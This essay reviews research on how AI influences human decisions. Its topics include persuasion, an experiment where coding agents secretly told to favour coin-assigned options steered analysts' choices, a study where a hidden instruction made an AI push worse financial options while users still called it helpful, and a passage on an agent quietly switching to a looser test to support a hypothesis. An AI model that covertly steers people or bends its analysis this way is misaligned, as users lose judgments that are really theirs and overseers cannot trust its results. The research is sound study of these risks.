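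Liu and colleagues examined whether the wording of the chats in their study explained why Claude was more persuasive than humans. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders 14, but when the researchers considered several features of the text together, word count did not clearly explain Claude's advantage. Only the use of words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", did. In the debater study, the AIs used fewer such words than the humans and were still more persuasive. Sounding certain may help more on a quiz question, where people want to know whether their partner knows the answer, than in a discussion of policy.

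Long explanations also make people more confident that an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to use a model's explanations to estimate how likely its answers to factual questions were to be correct. In the experiments that varied length, long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

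People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to whether their answers were right than people's judgments were, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, but the models' ordinary explanations did not convey these probabilities. In cases where the stated certainty matched the internal probability, people judged the AI's accuracy better, although their own answers did not improve. These were early models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), and newer ones may express uncertainty more accurately.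 But the effect of length comes from the readers, so there is no obvious reason for it to have gone away.

### Models that read other models' arguments

Length can also sway an AI that has to decide between other AIs' arguments. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with no human participants. One model read the answers and reasons of five others before giving a final answer. Four of the five tried to answer correctly, and the researchers instructed the fifth to argue for a wrong answer, at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs.

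On most tasks, the deciding model's accuracy fell as the misleading argument got longer. On a set of questions about social bias, a small model lost 3 to 4 points. A model twice its size lost about 10 points on questions where the text contained enough evidence for the right answer, but was hardly affected where the evidence was ambiguous. Longer arguments also gave more reasons, so the deciding model may have responded to the reasons rather than the length. Ko and colleagues did not test longer correct arguments, which might have helped as much as the misleading ones hurt.

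This evidence is only about AI models, and the models tested are small by current standards. It could matter to a mixed team that asks one AI to summarize a thread written mostly by another AI. The summary might give the longest contribution too much weight before any person reads it.

### From one listener to a group

Participants in these experiments talked to one partner at a time, so the results apply most directly to an AI that advises each team member privately. In the debater study, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. If three colleagues opposed a plan and each talked to such an AI alone, the chance that at least two would end up supporting it would be 47 percent, assuming they decide independently. With human persuaders, the chance would be 15 to 27 percent. A majority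 vote can therefore make the AI's advantage over human persuaders larger than it is with individuals.

In an open discussion, a colleague who knows that one of the AI's claims is false can tell everyone, and Liu's results suggest that people who catch an AI in an error trust it less afterwards. But at the debaters' pace, writing a reply as long as one of the unrestricted AI's messages would take almost nine minutes. If colleagues can answer only two or three of the AI's points, others may assume that nobody disputes the rest.

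AI members in group experiments have written much less than this. The AI in Choi and colleagues' survival teams averaged 31 words per message, which is shorter than the debaters' messages. That is human length by the standard of the debater study, but it is almost four times the length of the students' messages. Nobody has tested whether an AI's advantage in a group depends on how much it writes or on how much more it writes than the other members.

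An AI that addresses a whole group can't hold a separate conversation with each person, but this may make it only slightly less persuasive. In the earlier Hackenburg study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, about two thirds as much as a conversation. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Members who only read the AI's reply to someone else could therefore still move substantially towards its view.

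The biggest difference between these studies and a mixed team is that an AI team member usually has no assigned side. In both Hackenburg studies, the researchers told the models what to argue for, and Claude in Liu's study had to defend wrong answers half the time. An AI that argues for the answer it calculates to be right will defend the truth as often as it is accurate, and it can change its answer. It may also express uncertainty, though Steyvers's results suggest that early models did not do this well.

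AI changes people's views even when it isn't instructed to persuade them, though less than when it is. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models and encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner. About 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. The study compared the shifts with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Average opinion tended to move in the same directions in both. The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the AI conversations did not, perhaps because participants didn't have to face a person who disagreed.

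An AI may not need arguments to influence a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents changed which conventions groups of people settled on, just by taking part in repeated interactions. Counting claims or testing whether people accept a particular answer would not detect this effect.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for teams than for political campaigns, because a team that votes at the end of a discussion votes when the effect is strongest.

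## Do people notice when an AI has settled a question that has no single right answer?

A colleague who suspects that the AI swayed the records meeting can wait and see how long the job takes. But a question of value has no right answer, so no later result can show whether the AI's influence was justified or too great.

Technical work has the same problem. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) points out that research on over-reliance usually assumes that each decision has a right answer. Many expert decisions are judgment calls, in which the evidence supports more than one option and people choose differently because they start from different assumptions. These calls make up more of an expert's work as AI systems take over the tasks with checkable answers. The three researchers tested an assumption that people usually make, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents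 shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

The study recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate the effects of policies or treatments. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyzing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advice service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent.

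The analysts had to make four choices to get an estimate. *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the share who went along with their agent on each choice.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Chose what the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms count equally | Bigger producers count for more | 90% |
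| Method of comparison | Changes from before to after enrolment | Levels, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership | 81% |

Any of these choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the threshold the board had set. The board had not defined productivity. Whether to count a small farm as much as a large one is a value judgment as well as a statistical choice, because it depends partly on whom the cooperative is meant to serve.

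For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, bring it up at the right moment and make the best case the data allowed. It had to stay honest and was supposed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had been assigned a side.

An analyst and an agent who both read the data well would often agree even if neither influenced the other. But a coin flip decided which option each agent favoured, so the agent's preference had no connection with the data, the analyst's training or the merits of the options. If analysts whose agents favoured yield per hectare chose it more often than the others did, the agents must have caused the difference.

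Over the four choices, analysts sided with the agent 86 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues also calculated a flip rate, the probability of choosing an option when the agent favours it minus the probability when the agent favours the other one. It was 72 percentage points, with a plausible range of 60 to 83. The two figures are consistent. If 72 percent of choices followed the agent, whose side was set by a coin flip, and analysts would have made the other 28 percent the same way regardless, the agent would match half of those 28 by chance, and 72 plus 14 is 86. The agent's influence weight was therefore roughly 0.72 and the analyst's 0.28.

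The flip rate was one of four quantities that the researchers registered.

| Effect of the agent's leaning on | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

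The second row is based on 38 cases in which an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. The analyst switched sides in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. Those percentages suggest about 12 switches in 20 cases and 1 in 18, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In one case, the analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

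The last two results are not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured ending it. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with an effect twice as large as the one observed. The agent may also have had little left to influence by then, since an analyst whose estimate is well above the threshold has an obvious recommendation.

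The agent could still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers used only the four earlier coin flips to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. They were right 82 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 percent of the time. With at most 50 recommendations to predict, some of that improvement may be luck. But we would expect such an improvement if the four choices largely determined the estimate and the estimate largely determined the advice.

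KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, mentions some weaknesses. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had two years of experience or less. Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent also had instructions to argue for one side.

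Each analyst worked alone with one agent, so any conclusion about groups is an inference. If three colleagues consulted agents that favored the same option, and each had an 86 percent chance of following the agent, a vote without discussion would produce a majority for that option about 95 percent of the time. A discussion could go differently, because some analysts held their ground when the agent disagreed, and in a meeting they would present the other option to everyone.

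### What the analysts could notice

Afterwards, without access to the chat, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the alternative. Of the analysts, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The analysts had adopted the agent's reasons, which goes further than picking up an AI's vocabulary. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

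The 15 percent figure needs cautious interpretation because the survey asked for reasons, and people who accept a colleague's argument normally give the argument without naming the colleague. The analysts knew they had worked with an agent and heard its opinion. They also remembered most of their choices accurately, and nearly half did not describe the recommendation as mainly their own.

The analysts couldn't know that the agent would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed differently, and according to KIberblick, none of them suspected it. An analyst sees only one conversation, in which a competent partner gives sensible reasons, and nothing in it shows what the agent would have said in another. The analysts' confidence didn't reveal the agent's influence either. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had taken the agent's side on all four choices rated their confidence at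 71 on average, and the others at 73.

In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI does not fully reveal its influence. A reviewer would also have trouble detecting that influence, because checking for errors finds nothing when the AI has chosen between two acceptable options.

This may also be why expertise offered little protection. A second Chinese report, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, though with 50 people the study could have detected only large differences. Expertise does seem to help where work can be invalid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were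 more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's output. An expert can spot a broken calculation, but choosing to measure yield per hectare is not an error that expertise would reveal.

People can approve of an adviser that misleads them even when one option is clearly better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions, each with four options, one of them designed to be the best. Some participants talked to an AI with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which raised preferences for the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, between 79 and 87 percent of participants still called the misleading advisers helpful,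 compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral adviser, so they had noticed something, but not much. Someone who later compared the products could discover the mistake, but the analysts could not.

### The same leaning for everyone

Outside the laboratory, agents have preferences even though no coin flip assigns them. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options (the four analytical choices and the recommendation) in 91 percent of runs. An agent's default therefore pushes analysts in the same direction, whereas a coin flip would push different analysts in different directions.

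The researchers warn that this could create a false consensus among teams that use the same model. Suppose analysts' own preferences are evenly split between two options and each choice is independent. Without an agent, two analysts would agree on a given choice 50 percent of the time and on all four choices 6 percent of the time. If both have an agent that favours the same options and each follows it 86 percent of the time, those figures rise to 76 and 33 percent. Someone who compared their reports would take the agreement as confirmation, although much of it came from the shared model.

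Defensible choices can also lead to a conclusion somebody wants. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told coding agents to pick, from several defensible analyses, the result that best matched a hypothesis. One agent's numerical estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions supported the hypothesis almost every time, so a team that checked only the numbers would have missed the effect. In one run, the agent noted that the conclusion depended on which summary statistic it used, then chose a looser rule over the test its own plan called for.

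### A charity budget

An AI can also change a group's decision when nobody has given it a side. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide a total of $7,200 in real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members wrote down how they would split money among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then wrote down a split again. Groups whose members agreed more had more say in where the money went.

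Each of the 225 groups in the main experiment had one round without AI and one with each of two AI facilitators. One facilitator mostly summarized, while the other watched for problems such as premature agreement and stepped in with questions. Neither significantly increased agreement, but groups without a facilitator already ended close to full agreement, which left little room for an increase.

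The facilitators did affect who got the money. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of a round's budget with the questioning facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. The larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share, which would be 33 points. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons, which increases the risk of a chance finding, but a result this strong (p below 0.001) would appear by chance in 18 comparisons less than 2 percent of the time.

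Based on the transcripts, the researchers think the facilitators steered groups by repeating what people had proposed. If one member suggests an unusual split and the facilitator restates it in a summary, everyone else starts from those numbers. The incentive to agree probably helped, since any concrete proposal is useful to a group that has five minutes to converge. However, this doesn't fully explain why the average fell. Repeating unusual proposals would raise some groups' numbers and lower others', so the average would fall only if the facilitators repeated mostly low proposals.

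That also means the 5.5 points could greatly understate the facilitators' influence on individual groups. If a facilitator raised a charity's share by 10 points in half the groups and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the average would not change. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 72 points in the analysts' experiment, where the researchers knew the direction of each agent's influence.

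No group could have noticed the steering, because none saw what it would have decided without the facilitator. Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and 196 comments from these participants praised it for including everyone. Yet participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The researchers measured inequality by the variance in the number of messages that a group's three members sent, which was 2.22 without AI, 2.39 with the summarizing facilitator and 2.14 with the questioning one. Differences this small could easily arise by chance. People also wrote slightly less with a facilitator, about 14 messages per round instead of 15.

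Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The term may be a little strong, because someone who sends four messages and sees the facilitator repeat their point may have been heard better than someone whose four messages everybody ignores. Counting messages can't detect that difference. But survey measures of equal participation did not improve either, so the praise is weak evidence that quieter members gained any say.

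In a smaller experiment that compared three models as facilitators, people liked the wordier ones better. They preferred GPT-5 mini, which wrote about 85 percent of the words in its groups, to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote about 65 percent. Students in the five-week classroom study also rated their AI more helpful when it wrote more.

### Persuasion or deference?

One can object that nothing went wrong in the analysts' experiment. The agent gave honest arguments for reasonable options, and the analysts accepted them, as people accept good suggestions from colleagues every day. Agonizing over two defensible options wastes time. Working with the agent also seemed to pay off. Three of the 50 analysts made serious errors, compared with 6 of another 11 who had chosen to work without AI, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. (Those 11 picked their own way of working, so they may have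 differed from the rest in skill as well.)

A coin flip decided most of the analytical choices. The options were equally defensible but led to different results, and whether the farms kept their advice service depended heavily on which options were chosen. When a colleague argues for weighting all farms equally, the preference usually comes from experience or from a view about what the cooperative owes its members, and others can question it. The agent's preference had no such basis to question. The board had asked for an expert's judgment, but the result the expert signed came largely from four coin flips.

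I find it useful to separate two claims here.

The coin shows that the agent settled the choices, but not how. A person is persuaded if the reasons change their mind, and defers if they accept the recommendation because of who made it. Someone who hears only one side will end up with the option the coin picked, whether or not they weigh the argument carefully. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or deferred.

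The other findings don't show whether the analysts were persuaded or simply deferred to the agent. Repeating the agent's arguments fits persuasion, but a person who went along and then had to give reasons would probably give the same ones. On 39 percent of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference, although some may have silently agreed. The agent stated its view first on 77 percent of the choices, perhaps often before the analyst had formed one. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so even those who thought hard about its argument usually saw the case for only one option.

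A better measure would vary the reasons separately from the recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does something similar for everyday dilemmas. Participants compared three AI advisers. One matched both the decision their values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. This comparison tests whether people care about an adviser's reasons when they choose whom to ask, but not whether the reasons change their minds.

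To distinguish persuasion from deference, researchers could repeat the coin-flip experiment with some agents that name an option and give no argument. If the flip rate stayed near 72 points, the arguments would have contributed almost nothing, and deference would better describe the effect. If it fell to 20, most of the effect would have come from the arguments. The test isn't perfect, because experts can often guess the reasons behind a bare recommendation, and deferring to an adviser with a good record can be sensible.

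In another version, the agent would make the best case for both options and then say it favours the one the coin picked. Any effect the coin still had could not come from people hearing only one side. This version also gives a way to judge the AI's influence on questions of value, where answers can't be scored for accuracy. If people who have heard both cases still choose differently depending on a coin they can't see, the AI has more influence than its reasons can account for.

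## When does a group decide better by giving the AI more say?

A group can also give an AI too little influence. In the example from the records meeting, a weight of 0.7 was too high because the AI typically missed by 1.4 weeks and its colleagues by two. If the AI typically missed by only 0.7 weeks (an error variance of 0.5), its warranted weight would be about 0.73. A group that counted all four estimates equally would then have an expected squared error of 0.78, which is lower than the three colleagues' error without the AI (1.33) but higher than the AI's error alone (0.50).

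### Better than people, worse than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. When the people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

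Most of those AIs were older systems that could only make predictions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with an AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. But the two reviews agree closely even though they share almost no studies.

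People who get advice from an AI may do worse than the AI alone because they follow it too rarely or because they follow it on the wrong occasions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined both possibilities using more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AIs were right 77 percent of the time. When an AI disagreed with someone, the person switched to its answer in 34 percent of cases where the AI was right and 20 percent of cases where it was wrong. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answer. These averages imply that they ended up right in about 52 percent of disagreements, and would have been right in about 62 percent if they had always sided with the AI.

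Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This person would side with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong. Compared with giving people advice, this procedure would let through many more of the AI's mistakes but still raise overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, because the AI was right in most disagreements. In the medical trial with planted errors, by contrast, the physicians would have done better accepting fewer of the AI's answers.

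*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found similar reluctance in ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. Seeing the response raised the workers' accuracy from 61 to 82 percent. Those who had GPT-4o reached 85 percent, but the model alone got 88 percent. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

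When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers chose its answer 70 percent of the time. A rule that weighed each worker's confidence against the model's accuracy would have chosen the model's answer 92 percent of the time and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points. But the rule used the model's success rate on each question over up to 50 attempts, which nobody in a meeting would know. With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account.

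### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In all of this research, one person decided with the help of an AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* also tested pairs of colleagues. In 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool that ran mainly on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

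Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. An individual with AI did about as well as a pair without it. The evidence that AI helps pairs is weaker, because the difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The researchers also conclude from the experiment that AI helps reduce the dominance of one colleague over another. Evaluators rated how technical each proposal was. Without AI, the pairs' proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, which the researchers think reflects the more influential partner's specialty. With AI, most proposals fell in between.

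That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers inferred each partner's influence from the proposals instead of measuring it. The clustering was also slight. The bimodality coefficient, which tends to be higher when a distribution has two peaks, was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. A flat distribution scores 0.555.

The same change also happened among people who worked alone. Without AI, commercial specialists proposed commercial ideas and research specialists proposed technical ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. These people had no partner to dominate them, so the AI must have drawn their proposals towards the middle in some other way. It may have done the same in the pairs without making the discussion any more equal. The AI wrote more than 75 percent of the sentences in many of the final proposals, so it may have replaced a dominant colleague as the main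 influence on the result.

The AI's influence seems to have been more useful for producing ideas than for choosing among them. Everyone came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. The ideas were better on average with AI, but participants with AI picked their best one only about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI. Picking at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. Participants with AI still picked better ideas than people without it, because their whole set was better. They may not have asked the AI for help with choosing, so the result does not show that the AI chooses badly.

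### Pairs making advertisements

An AI can also do part of the work itself. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad.

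People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages than people with a human partner, and a larger share of their messages concerned the task. They made 73 percent fewer edits to the text. The AI wrote about 58 percent of the text in its pairs, compared with an average of 50 percent, by definition, for a partner in a human pair. But in the survival teams, students who worked with an AI tended to write fewer messages. Someone whose only partner is an AI has to direct it, while in a larger team a colleague can do that.

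The pairs with an AI produced 50 percent more ads per human worker than the human pairs. Going by the published totals, a person with an AI made about 5.8 ads and each person in a human pair made about 3.9, so a human pair still made more in total (about 7.7). Raters scored the AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The AI pairs' texts were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, they found no significant difference in clicks, cost per click or viewing time.

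No one in the experiment worked alone, so it compares an AI partner only with a human partner. It also tested only pairs, which have no third member for the AI to crowd out, so the result does not show how an AI that writes most of the text would affect a larger team.

### When the AI has read the same evidence

An accurate AI may still give the group no new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who does not realize that an AI's recommendation already takes a patient's test results into account. If the physician adds those results to the recommendation, the physician counts them twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

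Suppose a manager has three independent clues about whether a supplier will deliver on time, and each is right 70 percent of the time. The majority of the clues will be right 78.4 percent of the time.

Now an AI that has read only the first clue reports what that clue suggests, and the manager counts the report as a fourth clue. This matters only when the first clue contradicts the other two, which happens 21 percent of the time. In those cases the manager should side with the other two clues, which are right 70 percent of the time. But the count is now two against two, so the manager tosses a coin and is right only half the time. Overall accuracy falls by 21 percent of 20 points, or 4.2 points, to 74.2 percent.

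The table shows what happens with other AIs if the manager always adds the AI's clues to the count.

| Clues the AI has read | AI alone is right | Manager with AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 78.4% |
| One of the manager's three | 70% | 74.2% |
| Two of the manager's three | 70% | 78.4% |
| All three of the manager's | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Two that the manager lacks | 70% | 83.7% |

Three of these AIs are equally accurate alone, but one makes the decision worse, one makes no difference and one improves it. The first two rows also show how a more capable AI can do more harm. An AI that knows nothing does no harm, while one that knows a single clue gives it too much weight.

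Distrusting the AI can protect the manager. If the manager counted the AI's report as only half a clue, the first clue could never outweigh or tie with the other two, and accuracy would stay at 78.4 percent. But when the AI has two new clues, the same distrust would lower accuracy from 83.7 to 81.0 percent.

The problem could be worse in a group. Suppose two colleagues each pass on advice from a private AI, and both AIs have read only the first clue. That clue counts three times and the others once each, so the group always follows it and is right only 70 percent of the time. The colleagues would mistake the repetition for broad agreement.

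Kong and colleagues derive a general formula for one person and one AI. Let τ_H be the amount of evidence the person has, τ_A the amount the AI has, and λ the share of the AI's evidence that the person already knows. Someone who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap is right with probability

Φ( (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 2λτ_A lowers accuracy because of double counting.

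If τ_H is 1, the person alone is right 76.0 percent of the time. With an overlap of 90 percent, accuracy at first falls as the AI improves, but only to 75.1 percent, when the AI has about 29 percent as much evidence as the person. Accuracy then rises, and once the AI has more than 80 percent as much evidence, the person does better with it than without it.

The danger is therefore narrower than MIT's announcement suggests. In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Zewe (2026) writes that even the most capable AI won't help people who don't realize it is telling them what they already know. In the model, that is true if the AI has no new evidence. A capable AI with some new evidence helps even a person who ignores the overlap between its evidence and their own, although the AI may do even better alone.

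ChatBench shows little sign of the problem in practice. Kong and colleagues estimate an overlap of only 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, and people did better with either model than alone. The overlap was larger in maths, at about 20 percent, than in physics or moral reasoning. But participants answered each question before seeing the AI's response. Colleagues who have all read the same AI summary before a meeting would probably share much more of its evidence.

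### When more weight helps

An AI deserves more weight than its colleagues only on tasks where it is more accurate than they are, and its relative accuracy can change from task to task within a project. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who left more of the writing to the AI produced better text but not better images. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a team should judge an AI separately on each part of the work. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too.

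The AI's errors also need to differ from the group's. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Yet when a model left the correct diagnosis out of its top five, an individual physician named it 30 to 38 percent of the time. Adding physicians therefore improved results even when all five models were combined. The researchers weighted each model by its measured accuracy and combined the answers by computer, so the models had no chance to talk physicians out of correct diagnoses, as they might in a discussion.

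If people can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, they can give it more weight when it is right. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying bird images were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

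If people's errors were independent of the AI's, then when only one of the two was right, the bird classifiers would have picked the right answer an estimated 86 percent of the time, and the review readers about 60 percent. Always following the AI in these cases would have been right 39 percent of the time for the birds and 69 percent for the reviews. The review readers would therefore have done better to give the AI more weight, while the bird classifiers were right to judge each answer for themselves.

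People may get better at judging when to rely on an AI if they find out which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. When people got this feedback, AI explanations were associated with better results than either the people or the AI achieved alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. The comparison is tentative, because few studies gave feedback and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. But it fits the earlier finding that people kept following an AI that was always wrong unless they learned the correct answers. A team without feedback may do better if it decides in advance how much weight to give the AI, based on the AI's record on similar questions, instead of deciding each time by how convincing the AI sounds.

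## Does hiding who said what reduce an AI's influence?

A team that decides in advance how much weight to give an AI still has to stick to that decision while the AI argues. Another remedy is to have people judge each message without knowing who wrote it. Hiding authorship can mean three different things, which block different routes to influence.

### Three ways to hide a source

One design gives every participant a pseudonym and marks which one is the AI. The three colleagues and the AI in the records meeting might become Blue, Green, Red and Yellow. Nobody can defer to Blue for being head of department, but everyone can see that Blue has made three good points. Because Yellow is marked as the AI, people can still apply whatever they believe about AI to its messages. A second design removes that mark, so the AI looks like any other participant. A third also removes the pseudonyms, so readers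 can't tell whether two messages have the same author.

| Design | Rank and reputation from outside | Beliefs about AI | Reputation earned in the discussion | Amount of talk, speed and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms for everyone, AI marked | Hidden | Still apply | Still applies | Unchanged |
| AI not marked | Hidden if people use pseudonyms too | Apply if people guess which one it is | Still applies | Unchanged |
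| Pool with no names | Hidden | Apply to messages that sound like an AI | Hidden | Unchanged |

All three designs work by changing what people believe about a source. An AI that gains influence by writing most of the words, answering first or having the best arguments can do so just as well under a pseudonym like Yellow.

Pooling also hides which messages share an author, which could make an AI more influential. If Yellow gives six reasons for 13 weeks in six messages, readers who see the name know that one participant holds that view, but in a pool the messages may look like the opinions of several people. Suppose that the AI writes half of the messages, that readers who see names count each participant once, and that readers of a pool count each message once. With three colleagues and the error variances from the earlier example (4 for each person, 2 for the AI), pooling raises the AI's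 weight from 0.25 to 0.5 but hardly changes the expected squared error, which goes from 0.88 to 0.83. With ten colleagues, pooling raises the AI's weight from 0.09 to 0.5 and the error from 0.35 to 0.60.

### Rank in typed discussions

Early research on groups that communicate by computer gave some reason for optimism. *The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) studied groups of one high-status and three low-status members, who made some decisions face to face and others by email. Face to face, the high-status member dominated the discussion, especially when the decision called for that person's expertise. The high-status member was also more often the first to argue for an option, and first advocates had more influence than later ones. By email, members of both ranks were the first to argue for an option, and participation and influence were both more equal.

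More equal influence is not always better. Email reduced the advantage of expertise as well as that of rank, and an expert who has no more say than anyone else may have too little.

Later experiments did not find the same equalizing effect. In *Participation Equality and Influence*, Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1993) found that low-status members of three-person groups did not participate more equally or have more influence when they typed, though the researchers had expected both. The same researchers reported three further experiments in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), and status differences persisted both face to face and on computers. They attributed the 1993 result to people using each other's known rank to form impressions of one another. People in a typed discussion have little else to go on, so knowing someone's rank may matter more.

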